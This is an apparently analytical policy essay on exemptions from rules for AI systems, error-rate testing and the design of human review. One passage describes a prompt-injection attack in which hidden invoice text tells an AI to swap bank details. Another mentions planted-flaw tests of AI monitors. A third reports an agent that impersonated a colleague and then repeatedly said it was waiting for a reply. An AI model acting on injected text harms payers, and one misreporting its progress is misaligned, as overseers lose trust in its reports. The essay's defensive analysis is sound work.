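Britain's financial regulators have mostly chosen advice over new rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't plan AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI through existing frameworks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury suggested that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences so they can respond as fast as AI-driven attackers.

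On 19 November 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) reports that they are non-binding and separate from the regulators' formal consultation on cyber resilience, which runs until 26 February 2027. The regulators warn that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a software flaw within hours or days, which used to take weeks or months. They want firms to look for weaknesses continuously, and encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which fixes software without interrupting the service.

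Automatic patching removes the step where a person approves the change. Suppose a bank's change committee meets once a week and attackers need two days to exploit a new flaw. If patches arrive evenly through the week, about 71% of them will wait more than two days for approval. Skipping the committee avoids that delay, but a faulty patch can then reach the bank's systems before anyone has looked at it. A power plant might reasonably keep the approval step, because a bad update there could stop a turbine.

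The regulators don't treat AI as a replacement for the committee. They caution that advanced systems can give different results when they repeat the same assessment, so firms need to validate the output. They also want human oversight to be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". The last condition comes closer than anything in HIPAA, DORA or NERC's standards to requiring that the checker stop errors. A bank could test this with seeded errors, but the November practices don't require it to.

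## Whether adopting AI can justify an exemption

An organisation that thinks a rule doesn't suit its AI system can ask the regulator for an exemption, which is permission not to comply with a rule that would otherwise apply. A waiver is an exemption that a regulator grants on application, usually for a limited time. Supporters of exemptions for AI rely on four arguments:

- The rule assumes a human operator.
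- The AI performs at least as well as whatever the rule requires.
- Another control gives equal protection.
- The benefits outweigh the added risk.

Each argument can justify some exemptions, but only with evidence about the particular rule and system. Adopting AI does not by itself support any exemption.

### The White House request and the replies

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited the public to name federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The office argued that most federal rules predate modern AI and often rest on outdated assumptions about human-operated systems, among which it listed requirements for "human oversight, review, intervention, or continuous supervision". It suggested waivers, exemptions and pilot programmes where an agency can apply a rule flexibly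 and still achieve the rule's purpose. It said Congress may have to change the law where a statute itself requires a human decision-maker. It also said that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI.

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, replied in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that agencies should require measurable results instead of prescribing methods. For example, the maker of a driverless car would have to show a safety record statistically equal to or better than that of human drivers, but would not have to fit a steering wheel. TechNet also wants agencies to grant time-limited waivers for AI pilot projects, collect data on the outcomes and publish what they learn.

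The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favours free markets, made a similar case, but on cybersecurity it asked for different rules rather than none. It called security a prerequisite for AI that can grow and withstand trouble. It mainly criticised FedRAMP, the US government's process for approving cloud services for its own use. Approval takes 6 to 18 months and relies on the product hardly changing, but a supplier may retrain an AI model every week. R Street proposed cutting the approval time to 30 to 90 days for routine office tools and keeping the rigorous review for high-stakes uses.

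Two advocacy groups argued that adopting AI does not justify an exemption. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* called on the White House to withdraw its request for information, saying that AI should not get a "special pass" from consumer protection. EPIC argued that more protection is needed because lawmakers wrote the rules without AI in mind, and that relaxing the rules now would punish companies that had spent money to comply. Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) urged the government not to suspend any consumer-protection, labour, environmental or civil-rights law for the sake of AI "experimentation". It also pointed out that American companies lead the world in AI under the existing rules.

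That success shows that the rules haven't stopped the industry from growing, but some rules may still block useful applications, such as a truck with nobody on board to put out a warning triangle. EPIC's objection to a special pass is also stronger against a programme reserved for AI than against the ordinary waiver procedures that any company can use.

The two sides were partly talking about different rules. The clearest examples from TechNet and R Street concern steering wheels, rest hours and warning triangles. Public Citizen listed laws against deception, discrimination and inaccurate credit records, which protect people however a company makes its decisions. The real conflict is over requests to relax protections like these. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes one from the US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to relax lenders' duty to tell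 people why they were refused credit. That duty limits the use of models that nobody can fully explain, but applicants need the reason just as much when a model makes the decision.

Regulators have since done some of what the industry asked for. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, had asked the Federal Reserve to make sure that its 2011 guidance on model risk didn't apply to generative AI, according to Kraus. The guidance that replaced it in April 2026 excludes generative AI. In September the Department of Transportation published a strategy with plans for driverless-truck rules and federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). In October one of the department's agencies proposed dropping requirements for manual controls that driverless vehicles don't need, and another exempted driverless trucks from the rule on warning triangles.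 These steps affect vehicle equipment and bank guidance, and none of them lifts a rule that protects against attackers.

### Rules written for a human operator

Federal rules limit how long a truck driver can work without rest. TechNet calls such limits "structurally nonsensical" for a fully autonomous truck, and it has a point, because software doesn't get tired. But a rule can mention a human action and still guard against a danger that remains after the human has gone. To test the argument, a regulator has to ask what the rule is for:

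| Rule | Danger it guards against | Does the danger remain without a human operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Rest hours for truck drivers | Tired drivers | No, unless people supervise the truck remotely |
| Warning triangles around a stopped truck | Other vehicles hitting it | Yes |
| Human approval of AI loan decisions | Wrongly refused or approved loans | Yes |
| Access controls on patient records | Intruders and prying staff | Yes, and the AI's own account needs protection too |

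A duty to have people oversee AI is therefore more like the triangles than the rest hours. Lawmakers require the person because the system makes mistakes, and it keeps making them when the person leaves. An applicant can still argue that the person catches too few mistakes to be worth keeping, and the evidence in earlier sections sometimes supports that. But the applicant needs data on the catch rate to show this, and can't just point out that the rule mentions a human.

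The argument for an exemption largely doesn't apply to rules that protect against attack. A requirement to encrypt records, restrict accounts or cut off a supplier's remote connection doesn't depend on who or what does the work, and the HIPAA Security Rule already applies to programs as well as people. A particular provision may still fit AI badly. TechNet complains, for example, that audit rules for health data often presume that a specific clinician opened a record at a specific time, which is hard to apply when an algorithm learns from many hospitals' data without moving it. A regulator can fix that by specifying what the log should record for an algorithm, while still requiring the hospital to keep one.

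Some rules that require a human action also protect against attack. TechNet objects that federal cybersecurity standards often restrict automated control of critical infrastructure unless a person authorises it, which may delay the response to a fast-moving fault on the grid. It wants the rules to permit AI to act alone "while maintaining safety and cybersecurity standards". But the human authorisation is itself one of the security measures. If an attacker takes over the AI and tells it to disconnect a city from the grid, the operator who has to approve the command may be the last safeguard. Anyone seeking an exemption would have to replace that safeguard as well as show that the AI handles ordinary faults correctly.

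### What "at least as well" means

Whether AI performs at least as well can depend on what it is compared with. In the payments example, 20 errors would escape under the AI system without a checker, the same number as under the old software with one, so the company could say that it no longer needs a checker. But 14 would escape if the company used the AI and kept the checker, so removing the checker would increase escaped errors by 43%.

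A fair test of an exemption compares AI alone with the best arrangement that the rule would otherwise require. AI alone would sometimes still perform better, since people can overrule correct outputs. The Swedish mammography trial is a good model for the evidence, but a radiologist still read every examination, so its results can't support a full exemption from human reading.

An AI system can also lower the overall error rate while raising it for one group. Suppose a system cuts wrong loan refusals from 2% to 1% overall, but raises them from 2% to 6% among the 5% of applicants who are self-employed. The bank's overall figure would justify an exemption, but the increase among the self-employed would be grounds for refusing it. A regulator could approve the system for the other 95% of applicants and keep the human review for the self-employed.

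### How many clean cases prove a low failure rate

Suppose a company tests its AI system on n cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that seldom fails will often get through a short test by luck. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

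(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean cases. A single failure raises the number considerably:

| Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cases needed to show a rate under 1 in 10,000 |
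|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

These numbers apply only if the people reviewing the test cases notice every failure. If they catch 60% of failures, the test needs 50,000 cases with no failures found, instead of 30,000. Reviewers face the same problem as any other checker, since almost everything they look at is correct. Comparing the outputs with known answers avoids this problem.

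The test cases must also resemble the cases the system will handle later, and the system must stay the same. A company that processes 10,000 payments a month needs three months to collect 30,000 cases. If the supplier replaces the model after two months, the company has 20,000 cases for a version it no longer uses. It can keep old invoices with known answers and run each new version on them, which takes hours instead of months, but old invoices won't contain next year's layouts.

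A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. To show a failure rate below 0.2% with such a test, a company needs 1,500 cases. A system that fails 0.1% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. An applicant with such a system should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

This kind of testing may take years for very rare and serious harms. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. TechNet's performance-based standards are sensible in principle, but a regulator that adopts them has to decide what companies may do before their fleets have driven that far. It can accept evidence on more common events, such as minor collisions, if these predict serious ones. It can also limit the number of vehicles, so that a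 fleet that turns out to be dangerous does less harm.

Under this calculation, a company needs more evidence when a failure could do more damage. A tool that sorts office mail might need a few hundred cases without a failure, because a 1% failure rate would do little harm. A system that releases large payments needs far more. If the company can't collect enough cases, it doesn't know whether the exemption is safe, and a lack of known failures shouldn't count in favour of the exemption.

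### Why a clean record says nothing about attacks

The 3/n calculation treats future cases as random draws from the same supply as past ones, but an attacker chooses the case. Suppose the payments system has handled 30,000 ordinary invoices without a failure. A criminal then sends it invoices with hidden text telling the AI to replace the supplier's bank details (an attack called prompt injection), and keeps changing the wording until one works. The criminal can then send the successful version hundreds of times. The system's failure rate on these invoices may be close to 100%, even though it is still below 1 in 10,000 on ordinary ones.

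More ordinary invoices, however many, would not have exposed the weakness, because none of them would have contained the hidden instructions. Even 30,000 examples of known attacks would prove little about an attack that somebody invents next month, and an attacker needs only one attack that works.

A clean security record also usually comes from a period when the protection was in place. A hospital that has required logins for ten years and never had a break-in hasn't learned whether it can do without them. To find out, it would have to remove them, which could expose every patient's records.

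Companies can test a system by hiring people to attack it, a practice known as red teaming. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that these testers couldn't get in with the time and tools they had. The results can help a company choose between two protections, but they don't give a failure rate for all future attackers. The performance argument therefore can't justify an exemption from a rule against attack. An applicant has to show that something else will stop the same attackers.

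### Replacing one protection with another

A compensating control is a measure that a regulator accepts in place of a required one because it gives equal protection. Regulators have long dealt with such substitutions, and the case of driverless trucks shows how the argument for them works in practice.

When a truck stops on a US highway or its shoulder, the driver generally has ten minutes to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, in three places along the road. In 2023 the driverless-vehicle companies Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons mounted on the truck's cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024. It saw promise in alternative devices, but found that the application didn't show how the companies would ensure an equivalent or greater level of safety (FMCSA, 2024). The request also covered "similarly situated companies"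 and beacons in "any configuration of similar effectiveness", so approval would have covered devices that nobody had yet described.

The companies therefore had to show that approaching motorists would be as safe with an exemption as without one, and not only that the rule assumed a driver who could climb out of the cab.

Aurora sued, and in October 2025 FMCSA granted a three-month waiver and Aurora said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) extended the waiver to other carriers whose trucks can drive without human help under set conditions. These carriers had to notify the agency and certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. They also had to report crashes and share performance data, according to Truck Driver News. FMCSA kept reissuing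 the waiver, most recently for July to October 2026. That October, it granted a five-year exemption, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*.

The arrangement's strengths were that it covered one piece of equipment, ended automatically unless the agency renewed it, and required the carriers to report what happened. But the evidence on crashes was thin. Truck Driver News reported that 34 of Aurora's trucks had used the beacons and that no carrier had reported a crash under the waiver. If those trucks had stopped 1,000 times without a crash, the 3/n rule would still allow a crash rate of up to 3 per 1,000 stops, and crashes into stopped trucks are probably much rarer than that with triangles too. A test of how early approaching drivers notice each device would be more informative than the absence of crashes. Field data from the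 waiver also can't explain why the agency changed its mind in October 2025, because the carriers collected it only after the agency granted the waiver.

Beacons start at once and, unlike triangles, don't require anyone to walk beside traffic to set them up. But one truck owner, quoted by CDLLife, objected that triangles need no power and stay visible even if the truck's electrical system fails completely. Beacons may therefore be better on an ordinary stop but may not work at all if an electrical fault caused the stop. An applicant who claims equal protection has to cover that case too, perhaps with a separate battery. According to Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension*, the exemption that Aurora requested would also apply to trucks with a human driver on board. That driver could put out triangles, so Aurora could not justify the exemption for those trucks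 by the absence of a human and would have to show that the beacons are as safe.

Another precedent is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) power to exempt vehicles from equipment standards, which the law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. In 2020, NHTSA let the delivery company Nuro omit mirrors and some other driver equipment from a small, slow vehicle that carried no people. R Street considers the limit far too low for commercial use and wants at least 100,000, along with a six-month deadline for decisions. But the limit keeps the damage small while nobody knows how the vehicles will perform, so raising it makes most sense for companies with a good record under the lower one.

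NHTSA is now trying to change the standards themselves. Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that the agency's proposal would remove unnecessary manual controls and allow special lights that identify driverless vehicles. Changing the rule has an advantage over exempting manufacturers one by one because everyone gets the same standard and the public can comment on it before it takes effect. Kraus similarly argues that self-driving cars need new standards, "not no standards".

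A second AI system is the obvious compensating control when a company removes a human check, but the two systems may make the same mistakes, as earlier sections described, and one hidden instruction may fool both. A company that wants to replace its human checker with another AI should therefore measure how many errors get past both systems.

### When the benefits outweigh the added risk

An applicant who can't show equal protection may still argue that the exemption does more good than harm. This argument is strongest when the rule itself causes harm. R Street says that FedRAMP's slow approvals keep federal agencies from receiving security fixes that commercial customers get immediately. Patients can also die because a medical tool is delayed. Kraus notes that Senator Ted Cruz, the leading advocate of AI waivers in Congress, cites AI tools that help stroke patients recover.

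The argument is much weaker when one group gets the benefits and another bears the risk. Suppose a bank saves $100,000 in a year by no longer having people review its AI system's loan refusals, and the system wrongly refuses 100 more applicants as a result. If each of them pays $3,000 more for a loan elsewhere, they lose $300,000 in total, three times what the bank saves. An application for an exemption that counts only the bank's costs would make the change look profitable. An attack on a power company or a hospital can cause outsiders a larger loss than the organization could ever repay.

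Federal agencies can already use a version of this argument for their own AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 set minimum practices for high-impact AI, including human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system after a written risk assessment, but must find that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. Only the first finding directly addresses whether the waiver is safe. Under the second, an agency could waive human oversight because it was too slow, without showing that anything else would catch the errors. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which is a reason to have someone else review the decision.

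### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced a much broader plan in the U.S. Senate on 10 September 2025. The *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would create a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. A company could request an exemption from almost any federal regulation that hindered its AI product, even a regulation that Congress had ordered an agency to write. Statutes and state laws would still apply, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

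The White House science office would forward each application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would have 90 days, extendable once by 30 days, to decide whether the benefits outweighed three kinds of risk. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume that it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency. The office could also propose waivers itself, and Kraus points out that it would then decide its own appeal if an agency rejected one.

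A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The office would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken the waiver's terms. Each year the office would also recommend rules for Congress to repeal or amend through a fast procedure that needs only simple majorities.

The bill would shift much of the burden of proof to the agency. A company would have to describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits were greater. But an agency that refused would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was and why no partial approval would work. In the truck case, FMCSA could refuse simply because the companies hadn't shown that beacons were as safe as triangles. Under the bill, it would have had to make a case against the beacons, and the White House could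 have rejected that case.

| Route | What the applicant must show | Limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMCSA exemption | Equivalent or greater safety | Three months for a waiver, five years for this exemption | FMCSA |
| Federal agencies' own AI | The practice raises overall risk or unacceptably impedes critical work | One specific system | The agency's chief AI officer |
| SANDBOX Act (not law) | Benefits outweigh the listed risks | Two years, renewable up to ten | The agency, then the White House on appeal |

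An agency would have to weigh the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices, but the list doesn't mention attacks. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A theft of patient records or a payment to the wrong account causes no physical damage, so an agency would have to fit it under one of the other two categories. Yet a hospital could apply for an exemption from the HIPAA Security Rule, because it is a regulation. The bill requires companies to report harmful incidents within 72 hours of when they occur, so a company that discovers a silent error a month later has already missed the deadline.

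Supporters of sandboxes disagree about what they are for. National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) argues that they should mainly give regulators evidence for better rules, not merely promote growth. The bill lists its purposes as new AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation. It does require companies to report risks and adverse incidents, but a small trial may not provide enough evidence to justify repealing a rule. If 2,000 customers use a product and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.15% under the 3/n rule, or 1,500 people among a million customers.

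The bill has not moved past the commerce committee, which Cruz chairs. It went there on the day he introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2750* still listed that as the latest action in May 2026. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* was still attacking the bill as a mechanism for broad deregulation. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

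A narrower plan for finance has also stalled. Section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, would create "AI Innovation Labs" in which financial firms could test AI under relaxed rules. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 organisations object that firms could deploy AI without supervision or enforcement. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that they accept AI may benefit consumers but want it to remain under existing financial rules. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 49–50 on 15 September on a motion to take up the bill, leaving it pending.

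A separate House bill on AI Innovation Labs has a safeguard that the SANDBOX Act lacks. According to Congress Docket, a firm would have to propose an alternative way of complying with the rule and show that its project posed no systemic or national security risk. The firm would then at least have to say what would replace the protection it wants to drop.

### What a defensible exemption would require

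Suppose a rule requires a power company to have an operator approve every switching command, and the company wants its AI to isolate grid faults without waiting for approval. The AI could act within a second, but the operator needs a minute, during which the fault can spread. This is a serious case for an exemption, because the rule may cause blackouts.

The application should name the exact provision and everything it protects against. Here the operator's approval guards against both the AI's mistakes and an attacker who has taken over the AI. The exemption should cover only fault isolation, on listed power lines, by a named version of the software. The company's other security duties should stay in force.

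The company should carry the burden of proof on both dangers. For mistakes, it should compare the AI acting alone with the AI and operator together, on enough faults to support the failure rate it claims. Real faults are too rare for that, so most of the cases would have to come from recordings and simulations, and an outsider should check that these resemble the actual grid. For attacks, the company needs a substitute for the operator's approval that still works when an attacker controls the AI, and independent testers should try to defeat it. If the company can't find one, it should keep the operator's approval, however well the AI handles ordinary faults.

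The people who bear the risk of an exemption should also benefit from it. Customers who might lose power should gain from shorter blackouts, and they should keep their right to compensation if the AI causes one. Savings on operators' salaries shouldn't count in favor of an exemption unless customers are protected at least as well as they would be without it.

The exemption should start small and expire soon, as the first truck waiver did, and the company should earn each renewal with new evidence. The regulator needs reports of wrong commands and near misses, including those that caused no blackout, and should be able to suspend the exemption the same day. Suspension is realistic only if the company still has operators who can do the work. A new version of the model should also suspend the exemption until the company repeats the tests. If the results hold up over several renewals, the regulator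 should rewrite the rule for every power company instead of renewing one company's exemption indefinitely.

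## Designing the review so that people catch errors

An organisation that keeps a human check can do a lot to improve it, but each safeguard addresses only particular causes of missed errors. A rest break, for example, won't help a clerk who doesn't have access to the invoice.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Errors are so rare that people stop expecting them, and nobody knows the catch rate | Making realistic seeds and keeping them from doing harm |
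| Limits on workload and shifts | Tiredness, boredom and haste | More staff |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | People give up correct judgements to agree with the AI | Much of the time the AI was meant to save |
| Independent source evidence | The checker has nothing to compare the output with | Slower checks |
| Explanations | The checker doesn't know what the output rests on | Wrong answers may become more convincing |
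| Training | People don't recognise the system's typical errors | Regular time away from the queue |
| Practice without the AI | Skills fade | Slower work during practice |
| Authority to intervene | People notice errors but can't stop them | More sound items held by mistake |

### Seeded errors

Airport screeners look for guns and bombs that almost never appear. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe how many airports deal with this. Software inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they caught it. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of these projected threats. EU rules require many airports to retrain screeners who fall below a minimum, and those screeners can't go back to work until they pass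 a test.

Seeding may also help people find real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't, although other differences between the airports could have contributed. The paper's own experiments were better controlled. Students searched for a rare T or O among similar-looking letters, sometimes with 50 seeded targets mixed into 150 ordinary displays. In one experiment, 81 students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets with seeds and 68.7% without. False alarms stayed below 2%.

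The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. Four-fifths of the seeds in that experiment were one letter, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose by only three points, which could have been chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that was never seeded didn't improve. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the commonly seeded letter but didn't inspect more items overall, which may explain these results. A bank that seeds only misread digits therefore shouldn't expect its clerks to get better at spotting payments to the wrong company.

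The students also saw far more seeds than an office could tolerate. At the same rate, a company with 10,000 payments a month would need more than 3,000 seeds. Using 50 seeds a month would probably have little effect on detection, and the main reason to use them is to measure the catch rate.

US regulators already require this kind of measurement outside airports. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), clinical laboratories must process some samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't, alongside patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues' organisation, Apollo Research, wants AI companies to do something similar with the staff who review AI agents' work. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. Apollo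 has tested two companies' AI monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

### Estimating the catch rate

Suppose a company plants 50 wrong payments in a month and the checker catches 35. The estimated catch rate is 35/50, or 70%. Chance affects a result from only 50 seeds, so the company also needs a range. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives one from the observed rate p and the number of seeds n:

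range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% range, z is 1.96. With p at 0.70 and n at 50, the true catch rate plausibly lies between 56% and 81%. More seeds narrow the range, but slowly:

| Seeds | Caught | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| 500 | 350 | 70% | 66% to 74% |

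The company can use this estimate to work out how many real errors the checker missed. If the checker also caught 14 real errors that month, and those were 70% of the total, there were about 20 real errors and it missed about six. Across the estimate's range, the number missed runs from three to 11. The uncertainty is wider still, because how many real errors the checker caught also depended partly on chance.

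The company should also count how many sound payments the checker held. Each seeded payment needs a tag that the checker can't see, so that the payment software blocks it if the checker approves it. Otherwise the test could send money to the wrong account.

Seeding raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. With 20 real errors and 50 seeds, about 0.7% of the month's items are wrong instead of 0.2%. If the company stops seeding, the catch rate may fall below 70%.

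Fifty seeded errors are too few to judge one person fairly. A checker whose true catch rate is 80% will catch 35 or fewer out of 50 about 6% of the time. In a team of 20 equally good checkers, about one will score that badly each month by chance. A manager who retrains the lowest scorer every month may therefore be retraining people at random.

Errors that turn up later provide a second measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects they find in AI-generated work, along with how serious each one was, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work. This measure doesn't depend on seeded errors being realistic, but it leaves out errors that nobody discovers.

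### Why seeds must resemble real errors

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the airport's projected threats. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags. A screener who learns to recognise the projections can get a high score without getting better at finding bombs.

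Planted errors can also be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, with ten planted errors in each of ten papers. The AI models found the original errors so easily that the test didn't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. To make it harder, the test's creator had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The equivalent in a payments queue is an extracted record that omits the note on the invoice saying it replaces one already paid.

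The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose 40 of the company's 50 seeds were misread digits, of which the checker caught 33, and ten were payments to the wrong supplier, of which the checker caught two. The overall rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%. But if real errors are split evenly between the two types, the checker catches only about 51% of them, the average of 82.5% and 20%. The company should therefore calculate a rate for each type and weight it by how common that type is among real errors. It will need more than ten seeds of the difficult type, since two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

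*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a design that a bank could copy. The researchers planted four types of error at three levels of severity, and included clean copies of each paper to count false alarms. They warn that these types may not match naturally occurring errors. A bank can make its planted errors more realistic by basing them on errors that customers and auditors found after approval, because its checkers have already missed those.

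Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so even tests with realistic planted errors probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

### Limits on workload and shift length

Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored his participants' attention to the clock, but his results don't show how long somebody can usefully review documents. A company can find out by comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift. It needs about 300 seeded errors in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. Six checkers who each review 50 seeded errors a month would take two months to review all 600, if every one fell in the first or last hour.

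Workload is easier to calculate. Checking 10,000 payments a month at one minute per invoice takes 167 hours. If the company limits each clerk to four hours of checking a day, or about 84 hours over 21 working days, it needs two clerks instead of one, although both can spend the rest of the day on other work.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that focused their effort, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

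Forcing people to slow down seems to help less than one might expect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several attempts that failed to stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets were rare, including making people wait before answering, showing them half the items at a time and pointing out the parts of a display they hadn't looked at. If a bank disables the "approve" button for ten seconds, its clerks may wait without checking more carefully.

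A limit on reviewers' workload also needs a plan for busy periods. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. Staff could work faster, but they would then spend the least time on the most dangerous cases. It is better to decide beforehand which work will wait.

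### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer is meant to protect their judgement from its influence, but it didn't help in the heart-sound trial. Participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's, and they often changed correct ones. The obvious improvement is to stop the same person from making the final choice.

In the payments queue, a clerk could type the amount from the invoice before seeing the software's figure. If the two figures differed, a second clerk would check both against the invoice without knowing which came from the software. Suppose the first clerk mistypes 0.5% of amounts and the software misreads 0.2%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second clerk would have to settle about 70 disagreements in 10,000 payments. An error would escape only if the first clerk and the software made the same mistake, or if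 the second clerk chose the wrong figure.

Hiding the AI's result from radiologists worked well in the ScreenTrustCAD mammography study but saved no time on the initial reading. Typing 10,000 amounts would likewise cancel much of the benefit of having software read the invoices, so a company might require this typing only for large payments or new suppliers.

The method also works badly when people and the AI disagree often, because somebody has to settle every disagreement.

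### Independent source evidence and explanations

A process often contains evidence that its output is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 tasks that teams of AI agents had failed. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 60 tasks) no agent acted on it. The mistakes typically started about a fifth of the way through the task.

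In one case, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A person who read only those reports would have had no reason to worry, but a quick look at the chat's list of users would have exposed the mistake.

The study's percentages are approximate because a single language model annotated each record. It examined whether agents used the evidence, and people might have done better or worse. It still supports giving reviewers the original records, because an agent that has ignored a piece of evidence is unlikely to mention it in its summary.

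Evidence is independent only if it comes from a source the error couldn't have affected. If a fraudulent email gives a supplier's new bank details, a clerk who compares the payment with that email will find that the details match. Calling the supplier on a number already on file takes several minutes, but it can expose the fraud. For ordinary invoices, showing the scanned page next to the extracted amount may be enough. For longer documents, an AI assistant can point reviewers to the relevant passages, as in the debt-collection study, but reviewers still have to look elsewhere for anything it left out.

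Explanations are a poor substitute for such evidence, since the experiments described earlier found no clear benefit on average and some harm when the advice was wrong. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops still wanted to understand how the AI reached its grades and what it was good at. A track record could meet part of that need without justifying the answer on the screen. For example, a clerk who reads that the system misreads one handwritten amount in 25 knows to check handwritten amounts, while an explanation of why the system is confident in $18,400 gives the clerk a reason not to check that figure.

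### Training and practice

Training about automation bias had mixed results in Skitka's flight simulator, but practice at recognising errors has better support. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies found that airport screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate, partly because many objects look very different in an X-ray image. International rules require screeners to repeat the training.

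Payments clerks could train on old invoices whose errors the company has already found, and see the answer after each one. Similar feedback seemed to help the programmers in the coding-agent study choose better checks. A slide that warns clerks not to trust the AI too much doesn't give them this kind of feedback.

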